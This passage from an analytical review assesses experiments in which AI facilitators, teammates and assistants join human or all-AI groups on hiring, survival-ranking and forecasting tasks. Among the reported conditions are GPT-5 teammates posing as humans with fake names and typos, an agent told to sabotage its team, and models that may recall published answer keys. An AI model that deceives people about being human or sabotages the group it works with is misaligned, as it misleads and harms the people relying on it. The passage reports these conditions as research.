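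Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what happens to a split group. If a committee must agree before it can hire anyone, helping it agree on the right person is a benefit. If the majority decides, some of the split groups would have chosen correctly anyway. Córdova and colleagues do not report how many individuals voted for the best candidate or how many groups gave that candidate a majority. If two of the three members were right in half of the split groups in every condition, the success rate under majority rule would be about 58 percent without AI and 66 percent with it, a gain of 8 points instead of 24. The true gain would be larger if AI mostly resolved splits in which only one member was right, and smaller if it mostly won over a single member who was wrong.

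In their supplement, the researchers give another reason to think that shared information was only part of the explanation. For each member, they worked out whether the ratings that person had read or heard gave the best candidate a clear lead.

| Members who could see that A was best | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups right | 15 of 33 right | 10 of 23 right |
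| Two or three | 9 of 18 groups right | 11 of 13 right | 16 of 23 right |

In 23 of the 46 groups with a shared facilitator, two or more members could see that A was best, compared with 18 of the unaided groups and 13 of the groups with private facilitators. Private facilitators raised the success rate even though fewer of their groups were well informed. Even among poorly informed groups, 45 percent of those with AI (25 of 56) voted unanimously for A, compared with 21 percent of those without it (6 of 28). Some members of these groups must have voted for A without having seen a clear reason to, perhaps because they trusted the colleague who favoured it or found the AI's arguments persuasive. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the AI affected which groups were poorly informed.

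The researchers also excluded 42 groups because someone did not cast a final vote, and six more because members wrote too little. They do not say how many of the excluded groups came from each condition. If AI affected how many people gave up before voting, the 138 remaining groups would be slightly less comparable across conditions than the groups originally assigned at random.

### Why the two facilitators had different results

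Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. The estimated effect was a loss of 8.6 points in one and a gain of 23.9 in the other, a difference of 32.5 points with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 55. But the experiments differed in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | City experiment (Alsobay and colleagues) | Hiring experiment (Córdova and colleagues) |
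|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| First choices suggested by members' facts | All for the same wrong city | One right, two wrong in different ways |
| Rule for weighing facts | None stated | Most "exceptional" ratings wins |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI spoke | Every 90 seconds, or on request | When an intervention scored above 70 |
| What it did | Asked for facts, tallied pros and cons | Summarized, nudged, argued for a rival |
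| Length of discussion | Ten minutes | At least five minutes |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the best city as the group's choice | All three voted for the best candidate |

**The outcome measure** probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments' results. In the city experiment, nearly all groups agreed anyway, so AI could hardly increase agreement. Requiring unanimity would have changed the result in at most 27 of the 281 groups. In the hiring experiment, half the unaided groups were split, so an AI that only helped people agree could have raised the score substantially.

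Members' first choices may matter just as much. Groups choosing a city usually had nobody who favoured Eldoron at the start, so someone had to change their mind before anyone could argue for it. Hiring groups normally had one member who already favoured the right candidate. Other experiments suggest that such a member matters. In Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, every group that succeeded with divided information had at least two members who initially favoured the right candidate. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, six of the seven successful teams without AI started with at least one such member.

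Starting with three different first choices also makes it harder for a group to agree in the first minute. When everyone starts with the same favourite, a facilitator that asks for more facts has to persuade a group that sees no reason to continue. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their task would have been harder if all the members had started with the same wrong candidate.

The stated rule made the AI's summaries more useful. A list showing that A has four exceptional ratings and B has three settles the choice for anyone who accepts the rule, but people reading Eldoron's pros and cons must still decide whether easy public transport matters more than a lively nightlife. The rule can't have been enough by itself, because unaided hiring groups had it too and only a third of them succeeded. The hiring groups' instructions also warned that members might have different information, but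 this probably doesn't explain their better results, since a similar warning did not help in the city experiment.

The effect of group size is harder to judge. In a larger group, more people can stay silent, and anyone who discovers the best option has more colleagues to persuade. But a facilitator also has more to do, and the AI in the city experiment did get more people to contribute. Each task had 30 facts in all, and a member could discover the right answer from a few new ones. In the city task, someone whose sheet gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron 2 needed to hear at least two facts to put Eldoron ahead, and someone with a score of 3 to 1 needed three. The hiring task was similar, so the amount of information to exchange probably doesn't explain the difference.

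GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, though newer models have since overtaken both, and it may have written clearer summaries and better arguments. But GPT-4o did get people to share more, as its designers asked. The groups in the city experiment failed to use their facts, and a better model with the same instructions would not necessarily have changed that.

The devil's advocate messages are a more plausible advantage because they challenged the group's favourite directly, whereas the facilitator in the city experiment never argued for or against a city. Every facilitator in the hiring experiment could use all three interventions, so the results don't show which intervention helped.

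*The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, separated two functions that other experiments have combined, asking members for information (inquiry) and pulling together what they have said (integration). Groups of three people and an AI discussed a hidden-profile task on the messaging service LINE. The AI performed one function in some groups, performed both in others, and stayed silent in the rest. The groups with the silent AI made the most accurate decisions. Inquiry brought out more private facts, but it also gave people more to keep track of, and their decisions got worse. People liked integration, but it did not get them to share more or choose better. The two functions worked better together than their separate effects would suggest, because integration offset some of the harm from inquiry.

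Hsu's results fit those of the city experiment, in which an AI drew out more facts but decisions did not improve. The facilitator in the city experiment both asked for facts and tallied them, so combining these functions does not guarantee better decisions. The two AIs with disappointing results apparently had no way to get people to reconsider their first choices. To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to compare the same facilitator with and without devil's advocate messages, in groups whose members all start with the same wrong favourite.

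### An AI that has facts of its own

Zercher and colleagues tested AI as a team member rather than as a facilitator. German-speaking students had to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Participants spent ten minutes memorizing their own share of the 40 facts, then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

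The AI was a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5. Teams typed questions to it on a laptop, and after an initial greeting it only replied to their messages. Its instructions were to treat all attributes as equally important and judge candidates by their good and bad points. Teams knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

Some teams had three people and a version of Alex with all 40 facts. Others had two people and a version with only the facts a third person would have held. The rest had three people and no AI. The researchers adjusted the chatbot until it gave its information correctly and recommended a candidate. The fully informed version recommended Gamma, and the partly informed version recommended one of the wrong candidates.

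Nineteen of the 28 teams with the fully informed AI, Alex, chose the correct answer, Gamma, compared with 7 of the 25 teams without AI, a gain of 40 percentage points (95 percent interval about 15 to 65). But Alex's recommendation was right by design, so the AI-alone baseline was in effect 100 percent. The other nine teams with AI, about a third, would have done better by accepting its advice. The AI helped the teams, but synergy was impossible because Alex already had all the information the people had.

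The result shows that an AI can correct a group's mistake when it has all the facts and the group asks for them. Asking seems to have mattered, since 18 of the 22 teams that got the full list of facts from Alex chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. But teams decided for themselves what to ask, so the more careful ones may have asked more. Zercher and colleagues also did not test teams that received the list without a recommendation, so the gain may have come from the facts, the advice or both.

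The partly informed AI is closer to the situation of most real groups, whose members' knowledge is not all in one place. It gave teams true facts they needed but recommended the wrong option. Eight of 28 teams succeeded, almost the same rate as without AI. Each of those eight had at least one member who had preferred Gamma from the start and could have argued for it whatever Alex advised.

These teams mentioned 58 percent of the private facts, compared with 39 percent for teams without AI and 79 percent for teams with the fully informed AI. As in the city experiment, sharing more facts was not enough to improve decisions. But the small sample leaves considerable doubt. The interval for the difference from unaided teams runs from about −24 to +25 points, which includes both a serious loss and a gain as large as the one in the hiring experiment.

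Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams distrusted the partly informed AI because nobody could confirm the facts that only it had. Participants did rate it as slightly less trustworthy than the fully informed version (3.21 against 3.47 out of 5), and teams questioned its answers more often. A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that the partly informed AI gave bad advice, and people may have noticed that it didn't fit what they knew. Of the 22 teams whose response to its recommendation was reported, 13 rightly rejected it. But only eight of all 28 teams with this AI chose Gamma, the correct candidate, so at least five of those 13 rejected one wrong candidate and then chose another.

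The teams with AI also had two people instead of three, because the researchers replaced one person with the AI chatbot to keep the distribution of facts the same. A chatbot that waits for questions contributes less to a conversation than a colleague who can object or volunteer a fact. The experiment can't separate the effect of adding a partly informed chatbot from the effect of removing a person. It does suggest that, on this task, two people with the chatbot did about as well as three people without it.

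### Facts that arrive early

A group may benefit more from an AI's useful information if it hears it before people have settled into a discussion. In *It depends on the timing*, Yan and Gurkan (2023) tested this with 47 teams of four, who met by video to rank five new energy drinks by likely profit. A chatbot posted three important facts in the chat, two minutes apart. About half the teams got them from the start of the 15-minute discussion, and the rest from the midpoint. Teams scored from 0 to 12 according to how close their ranking was to the correct one.

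Teams that got the facts early averaged 8.24, and teams that got them late averaged 6.54. The paper's test statistic is far too large for the reported p-value, but the averages and spread of the scores imply that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. This is reasonable evidence that timing had an effect, though the sample was small.

Yan and Gurkan propose that people who see the chatbot sharing facts at the start may follow its example, before the group has formed other habits. Members of the early teams rated their colleagues' information as more valuable, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.8. An automated analysis of their language also found more logical, structured talk in the first half of the discussion, when only those teams had the chatbot. It found no significant difference in the second half, when the early teams would have had to keep up the habit on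 their own.

The difference in scores could have arisen without any such habit. The early teams had all three facts after four minutes, which left 11 minutes to use them, while the late teams got the third fact with only three and a half minutes left. The chatbot sent three messages that the researchers had chosen in advance and did not respond to anything the teams said, so it was not really an AI. Since every team received the messages, the experiment can't show how much they helped compared with having no chatbot, or whether a sheet of paper with the same three facts would have worked as well.

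## What can survival ranking tasks show about groups that include AI?

In a survival ranking task, a group puts salvaged items in order of usefulness. The scoring gives partial credit, so it can show improvement even when the group doesn't reach the correct ranking, whereas most hidden-profile experiments only mark a group right or wrong. Members of a group doing the ranking task rely on what they already believe about survival, and an AI model on what it learned in training, rather than on facts the experimenter hands out beforehand.

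Four of these exercises are common. The psychologist Jay Hall was using the NASA moon task by about 1970, with an answer key from NASA specialists. In 1975, Paul Nemiroff and William Pasmore published Lost at Sea, in which a yacht fire leaves a group adrift. Researchers credit its key to the US Coast Guard. J. Clayton Lafferty and colleagues published the desert exercise, which follows a plane crash in the Sonoran Desert, in 1974. Its key came from Alonzo Pond, a desert specialist who had worked for the US Air Force. The winter exercise, from David and Frank Johnson's textbook *Joining Together*, follows a January crash landing in the woods near the border between Minnesota and Manitoba. Mark Wanvig, a former army survival instructor, wrote its key. The winter exercise has 12 items and the others have 15.

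### Scoring a ranking

All four exercises can be scored like the moon task, by adding the distances between the group's ranks and the expert's. The following example uses the top five items from the winter key. The lighter has no fluid, but its spark can ignite steel wool. Shortening is solid cooking fat, which also burns.

| Item | Expert's rank | Group's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette lighter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
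| Steel wool | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra clothes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Can of shortening | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Canvas sheet | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total error** | | | **6** |

A perfect order scores 0. With five items, random orders average 8, and the worst possible score is 12, which comes from reversing the expert's order. In general, *n* items give a random average of (*n*² − 1)/3 and a maximum of *n*²/2, rounded down. For 15 items that means about 75 by chance and 112 at worst, and for 12 items about 48 by chance and 72 at worst. An error of 45 on the 12-item winter task is therefore hardly better than chance, even though it is well below the maximum.

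Members usually rank the items alone before they talk, so the researcher can compare the group's ranking with theirs. Suppose the three members of this group had errors of 4, 8 and 10 on their own. Their average is 7.3, so the group's error of 6 is better than its average member's but worse than its best member's. Beating the average is easy, and a points system did it without any discussion in the moon experiment by Hamada and colleagues.

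Beating the best member is much harder, partly because of how that member is chosen. The researcher picks the best member after seeing the scores, which partly reflect luck. If four people rank 15 items at random, their error scores will average about 75, but the lowest of the four will typically be about 62, even though that person knows no more than the others. A fairer test would identify the best member on one ranking task and compare the group with that person on another.

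### AI teammates that posed as people

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, gave the winter task to 92 groups of three, who discussed it by text for ten minutes. In 28 groups, all the members were people. In the other 64, one member was GPT-5 presented as a person, with a human name, casual spelling and occasional typos. Half of these AI teammates had a supportive persona, instructed to praise ideas, invite opinions and build agreement, and half had a contrarian persona, instructed to challenge suggestions, interrupt any consensus and assert their own view. Participants learned of the deception only at the end, and fewer than three in ten had spotted the AI.

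Participants ranked the items alone before and after the discussion. Their errors averaged 46.1 beforehand, barely better than chance, and varied by group afterwards.

| Group | People scored | Average error after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 83 | 43.2 |
| Two people and a supportive AI | 60 | 37.3 |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | 60 | 32.5 |

The contrarian AI's advantage over the all-human groups is large, and it was still 9.7 points after Yan and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores and how they had argued. The supportive AI's advantage shrank to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. But the adjustment may remove part of the AI's benefit, because the AI could have helped by changing how people argued.

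These scores are for individuals. Each group also had to agree on a ranking, but the published comparison doesn't include scores for those rankings. So the experiment shows that people ended up with better answers, but not whether their groups made better decisions. One can happen without the other, since a teammate who keeps objecting may leave everyone better informed but unable to agree.

The contrarian's success could be due to dissent or to the accuracy of GPT-5's own answers. The AI that argued for rival candidates in the hiring experiment also did well, which fits the first explanation. But the contrarian had instructions to press its own opinion and the supportive persona had instructions to be flexible, so people in contrarian groups probably heard more of GPT-5's own answers about winter survival. If those answers were better than theirs, that could explain the gain without any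 benefit from disagreement. An AI-alone score, meaning GPT-5's own error on the same 12 items, would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

The AI was at least not reciting the answer key. In one sample message, the contrarian AI dismissed the lighter because it had no fluid, although the key ranks the lighter first.

In a larger study of the same personas, *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed 905 people who did the winter task, wrote a movie plot or discussed an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car. Some groups had two AI members and only one person. On the winter task, people with one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 of a standard deviation more than people in all-human groups. People with two *supportive* AI teammates also improved more, by 0.62, which can't be explained by dissent but could be explained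 by having two well-informed teammates. However, people with two contrarian AI teammates showed no reliable gain. These results are inconclusive because each two-AI condition had only about 30 people.

Both papers describe the same pilot test and have 60 people in each of the conditions with one AI, so they probably share participants, and the larger study isn't independent confirmation of the first. The larger study does add measures of the discussion itself. Groups with a contrarian AI had lower psychological safety, which is members' sense that they can speak up or make a mistake without the others holding it against them. Raters who didn't know which groups contained AI also judged those discussions to be worse, and they judged discussions with one supportive AI to be better than all-human ones. Those ratings alone would favor the supportive AI, but the contrarian AI's teammates learned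 more on the task with an answer key.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, measured only perceptions. After similar discussions, 786 people judged whether each teammate was human. They labelled AI teammates as AI 32 percent of the time and human teammates as AI 28 percent of the time, which is consistent with guessing. They also trusted supportive AI teammates more than contrarian ones (5.6 versus 4.9 out of 7), although the supportive persona did less for accuracy on the winter task.

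### Can a group tell who its best member is?

Individual scores also let a researcher check whether a group recognizes its most capable member. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), 748 people in groups of four discussed Lost at Sea and then elected a leader, whose score on the task affected everyone's pay. Members rated their willingness to lead, and each group chose between the two most willing.

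In 88 groups, members could see one another's names and pronouns. The leaders of these groups scored 14.5 percent below the best member on average, and 57 of the 88 were men, although men did not do significantly better on the task. In another 99 groups, members appeared as animals such as "Bear" and "Cat". Their leaders scored 10.7 percent below the best member on average, and 54 of the 99 were men. The gap was smaller because these groups chose the best member more often when that person was a candidate, but hiding identities did not help when capable people never put themselves forward.

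Qian and colleagues then simulated the same groups with AI models. Each AI agent received one participant's profile and the transcript of the real discussion, did the survival task, rated its willingness to lead and voted. The results are evidence about whether researchers could test an idea on simulated groups before paying for human ones. They don't show whether AI helps groups, because no AI took part in the human groups.

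The simulated groups' choice of leader depended on the model. When names were visible, groups simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the human group 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Groups simulated with Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly chose someone else, but their leaders scored only 2 percent below the best simulated member. Qian and colleagues describe Gemini as "mirroring" human bias and Claude as "masking" it, and suggest that Claude may use identity cues to correct for bias.

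Claude's simulated members had very similar scores, which could explain its result at least as well. When most of a group ties for the top score, almost any choice of leader looks good. In 82 of the 88 simulated groups, at least one man and at least one member who was not a man tied for the top score, compared with 32 of the 88 human groups.

### Why AI teams did worse than their best-informed member

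In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams made up entirely of AI agents could make use of knowing which member was best. They gave teams of four the moon task and Lost at Sea, and gave one agent in each team the official reasoning about how useful each item was. The agents stated their rankings, discussed them for four rounds and then gave final answers, which were combined by majority vote into the team's answer. The researchers told some teams which agent was the expert and instructed them to start from its ranking and move an item only for a clear reason.

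| Average error (lower is better) | Moon | Lost at Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent alone | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Team that didn't know which agent was informed | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| Team that knew which agent was informed | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Team of four informed agents | 16.2 | 19.1 |

The loss appeared when informed and uninformed agents had to reach an answer together. Four informed agents who talked to one another did about as well as one working alone, so discussion by itself did not cause the loss. Knowing who the expert was made almost no difference.

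Pappu and colleagues propose compromise as the explanation. In one moon transcript, the expert argued for ranking the portable heating unit low because the crew was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid but suggested eighth place as a middle position. NASA ranks the heating unit 13th, so placing it eighth adds five points of error on that item and displaces others. The agent should have adopted the expert's ranking, but instead treated it as one opinion to average with the rest.

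Two findings support this account. On the moon task, teams whose uninformed agents proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose agents deferred more did better. Larger teams also fell further behind, as expected if each extra member pulls the average away from the expert's answer. But the link with compromise was weak and not statistically significant on Lost at Sea. Causation could also run the other way, since a team that starts far from its expert has more disagreements to compromise on. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the habit of compromising, but say they haven't tested this.

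Changing the prompt improved the moon teams' rankings only by removing the discussion. An automated search for a more effective prompt cut the teams' error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The resulting prompt told the other agents that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy.

Compromise can also protect a group from a bad member. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's score barely suffered, although they ran each version only three times. Giving every member a little influence limits the damage a saboteur can do, but it also wastes an expert's knowledge. Which effect matters more depends on how confident the group can be about who the expert is, and in this experiment the researchers supplied that information.

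The paper's title is also broader than its results. The survival teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that are now well out of date. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on five question-and-answer benchmarks, four of them with teams that included stronger models. On those four, teams given no hint about which member knew best scored within about two percentage points of their best single model. They fell well short only of a much higher standard, the score a team would get if it always chose the right answer when any member had it. On the fifth, a set of mathematics problems, the team consisted of small or older models and scored about ten points below its best member. Pappu and colleagues say that human groups, by contrast, match their experts once they know who the experts are, but they base this on older studies, not on people doing this task. The pilot-hiring experiment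 gives a reason for caution about that contrast, because nine of the 28 human teams with a fully informed AI still chose the wrong candidate.

### How well justified are the keys?

All these scores assume that one published order is correct, including its more debatable placements. The winter key puts whiskey ninth, as an antiseptic or fuel, and newspapers tenth, as insulation and tinder. A competent instructor could easily reverse them, but a group that did so would lose two points, the same as for swapping the first and second items.

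Neither Yan and colleagues nor Pappu and colleagues report asking a second set of experts to rank the items, so it isn't clear how closely experts would agree. If two survival instructors typically differ by 15 points, a group with an error of 15 is performing like an instructor, and a further drop to 5 may only mean that its ranking has moved closer to the preferences of the answer key's author.

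The informed AI agents had the official reasoning for every item and still missed the official order by about 15 points on the moon task and 21 on Lost at Sea. These small models may have reasoned badly from good information. Or the reasons may not determine the order, in which case nobody could match it exactly except by luck or by having seen the answer key.

One decision can also affect many ranks at once. The winter key places the compass and the map last, which makes sense if the survivors stay put, and walking for miles through deep snow in street shoes at −32°C would probably kill them. But the scenario also tells them that the nearest town is about 20 miles to the southeast, which makes a compass seem useful. Someone who agrees with the expert on everything except staying put might rank the compass first and the map second. Those two items would each be ten places off and the other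 ten would each be two places off, for a total error of 40, compared with an average of 48 for random orders. Participants' starting average of 46 may therefore reflect a few strategic mistakes like this one rather than ignorance about every item. If so, an AI that persuaded people to stay with the wreck would greatly improve their scores by changing a single belief.

The total error can also hide a fatal mistake. If a team put oxygen last instead of first on the moon task but kept the other items in the answer key's order, oxygen would be 14 places off and the other 14 items would each be one place off, for a total error of 28. That score is far better than chance and close to the AI teams' average, even though the crew would suffocate. Researchers could guard against this by reporting the error on the top few items separately, or by asking the experts in advance which mistakes would be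 deadly and counting those.

The tasks are still useful for comparing groups. When researchers assign groups at random and score them all with the same key, any flaws in the key apply equally to every group. The difference in scores still shows that the AI moved people toward the expert's order. Whether it also moved them toward a better plan for surviving depends on how good the key is.

### When the AI may already know the answer

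A model trained on a published answer key can repeat the official ranking without working out what helps in the cold. New studies can add to this problem. Yan and colleagues, for example, print the full key to the winter task in an appendix, where later models can train on it. Pappu and colleagues note that even their small models did reasonably well on the moon and sea tasks with no extra information. Those models could have recalled the keys or used ordinary knowledge about water and signalling.

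A group whose AI teammate has memorized the answer key to the winter exercise will score well on it, but that advantage would not carry over to a new problem. The score therefore can't be used to judge how the group would do in a real emergency or with a business decision. Human participants can cheat too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that people taking part online can look up the answers during the task.

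The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to use its own knowledge. Qian and colleagues did something similar by prompting each agent to rely only on what the person it was playing would know. This kind of instruction can make recall less obvious, but it can't remove the answer from the model, and researchers have no simple way to tell whether the model followed it.

Changing the scenario is a better check for memorization. If the survivors' lighter is full of fuel, steel wool becomes less important, and if rescuers already know where the plane went down, so do the items for signalling. These changes should alter the ranking, so a model that still gives the published order has probably memorized it. The key's arbitrary placements also help detect memorization. Many sensible people would put the lighter near the top, but a model that also reproduces the whole sequence of middling items,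 including whiskey just ahead of newspapers, has very likely seen the key.

The most reliable option for a new experiment is to write a new exercise. Several specialists would rank the items independently, and the researchers would drop any item the specialists disagreed on widely and keep the key private until the experiment was over. This would avoid memorized answers and show how far experts agree, but the results would be somewhat harder to compare with those of the past fifty years. Forecasting tasks can also avoid memorized answers, because the answers don't exist yet when people predict.

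Even a new exercise needs an AI-alone baseline, because a model may know more about survival than its teammates without having seen the answers. The researcher would have the model rank the items by itself several times and compare its average error with the group's. In the winter study, people with a contrarian AI teammate finished with an error of 32.5. If GPT-5 alone would have had an error of 30, they had used most of what it knew. If its error would have been 5, they had used almost none of it, and giving them its list might have helped far more than ten minutes of argument.

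## What do forecasting tasks show about AI-assisted judgment?

When people forecast whether a bill will pass or how many planes will fly on New Year's Eve, researchers can check the forecasts against what happens later, so neither the participants nor the AI can have seen the answers beforehand.

In a large experiment from 2023, people forecast better with a strong language model than with a weak one, but the experiment didn't test people without AI. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people, which raises the separate question of whether people can still improve on the AI's forecasts.

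### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

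Squaring the error makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose an event has probability *q* and a forecaster reports *p*. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, show that the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 70 percent, 0.25 for 90 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent. If researchers scored the absolute difference instead of its square, the same person would expect 0.42 for forecasting 70 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent, so exaggerating would improve their expected score.

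Even a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.21 on events that have a 70 percent chance, because some of them don't happen. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same or equally hard questions.

A forecaster can also know a good deal and still score badly by giving probabilities too close to 50 percent. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models tend to do this. If a model says 60 percent for events that happen 85 percent of the time, it worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0625 (0.25²). Researchers can fix this with a statistical correction that pushes the model's forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, but a person reading "60 percent" in a chat window sees the uncorrected forecast.

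Averaging forecasts improves Brier scores for the same reason it improves guesses about a weight. Suppose one person gives an event a 50 percent chance and another gives it 90 percent.

| | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecast of 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Score of their mean forecast, 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

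Whatever the outcome, the mean forecast scores 0.04 better than the two people's forecasts do on average, because each forecast is 0.2 from the mean and the square of 0.2 is 0.04. If both people had said 0.7, averaging would not have improved the score. An AI adviser that moves everyone toward the same number therefore reduces the benefit of averaging, though it may improve each forecast by enough to outweigh that loss.

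### A good assistant and an overconfident one

In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot improves individual forecasts. In November 2023 they asked online participants six questions about the end of December, such as what the dollar-ruble exchange rate would be and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea. After exclusions, 991 participants remained.

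The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models. The researchers instructed one of these to reason like a *superforecaster*, someone who has been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. It started from how often similar events had happened, weighed the arguments on both sides and gave a range as well as a best estimate. They instructed the other to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group's assistant was an older, much weaker model with instructions not to forecast. Everyone had to send at least one message, and neither GPT-4 Turbo assistant could search the internet.

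The answers were quantities rather than probabilities, so Schoenegger and colleagues scored each forecast by its distance from the true value instead of using the Brier score. They limited the influence of extreme answers, then divided each error by the spread of the control group's errors on that question so that they could average errors across different units, such as rubles and flights.

| Average error (lower is better) | Weak model | Good assistant | Overconfident assistant |
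|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

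Across all six questions, errors were 24 percent smaller with the good assistant and 28 percent smaller with the overconfident one than with the weak model. The difference between the good and overconfident assistants could easily be due to chance.

The Bitcoin question strongly affected that comparison. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of computing power that runs to hundreds of millions in the units the question used. Many people seem to have given something like the price of a bitcoin instead, so their answers were too low by a factor of thousands. People with the overconfident assistant made this mistake less often, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent, significantly more than the overconfident one, which reduced them by 29 percent. This order is more plausible, but the researchers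 dropped the question only after seeing the results.

Extreme answers also led the researchers to change their analysis plan. They had intended to use only the control group's answers to decide how to limit extreme ones, but a few of these could make one group's average error hundreds of times larger than another's.

### Why did bad advice help?

The overconfident assistant gave worse advice. When the researchers asked the assistants the six questions directly, the good one missed by 4 to 55 percent. The overconfident one missed by 13 to 471 percent and was further off on every question. People who consulted it still did better than the control group.

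Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped, because both stronger assistants would discuss numbers and uncertainty, which may have made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that people had little idea of the right scale. The overconfident assistant's estimate of the world's daily airline flights was 46 percent too high, but that would still help someone a lot if they didn't know whether the answer was ten thousand or ten million. The scores fit this explanation, since that assistant's users had almost no error on flights by the experiment's measure. On the exchange rate, which most people could guess more closely, they did slightly worse than the control group, although that difference may be chance. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some people the assistant's number without any conversation.

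An assistant can improve people's scores without being a good forecaster. The result provides little evidence about how people would do if they already knew the subject and the assistant was confidently wrong.

The results also changed when the researchers combined each group's answers by taking the median forecast on each question, as a nominal group might, and averaging the errors of those medians. Across all six questions, the overconfident assistant's group had the lowest error, at 0.41, against 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.55 with the weak model. Without the Bitcoin question, that group had the highest error, at 0.28, against 0.11 and 0.15. So on those five questions, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate on average but their combined forecast much less accurate. This is probably because wild guesses hardly move a median if they fall on both sides of the truth,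 whereas this assistant's own estimates were too high on every question and would have pulled everyone's forecasts upward.

The remaining two tests in the published plan found no clear differences, but neither was very informative. The first examined whether weaker forecasters gained more from the AI, as weaker workers had in several studies of office work. The researchers had sorted people by skill using three short questions about probabilities and about what others would say. In the control group, people classed as skilled were not significantly more accurate than the rest, so this comparison could hardly show whether skill changed the effect of AI. The second examined whether AI helped more on hard questions. Only two of the six questions counted as hard, and one of those was the Bitcoin question.

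### What would people have done without AI?

The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues doesn't show whether people forecast better with a chatbot than without one, because everyone had one. They gave the control group a chatbot deliberately. If some people had only typed in six forecasts while others spent ten minutes discussing theirs with an assistant, any difference between the groups might have come from the extra time and attention.

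But the weak model may have affected forecasts too. It could have helped by explaining what a hash rate is, in which case the gain over no AI would be larger than 24 percent. It could also have wasted people's time or given them false figures. If people with no assistant would have had an average error of 0.75, rather than the control group's 0.89, the good assistant's gain would be 9 percent. If their error would have been 0.65, the good assistant would have made forecasts slightly worse. The researchers think the weak model is unlikely to have harmed forecasts but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. The weak model was also less capable than the other assistants and refused to forecast, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

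Later experiments don't settle the question. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) summarizes two from the same year. In one, by Kanis and colleagues, using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about business decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially when they were short of time. In the other, Camuffo and colleagues found that the AI's design affected whether people examined its output critically or simply handed it the task. The baseball experiment by Schumann and colleagues did compare groups with and without AI, but its mixed results from 34 games are weak evidence about teams of forecasters.

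### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

All these results depend on how good the AI was at the time, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat random guessing. Later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, which was worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By then, models were forecasting better than the general public.

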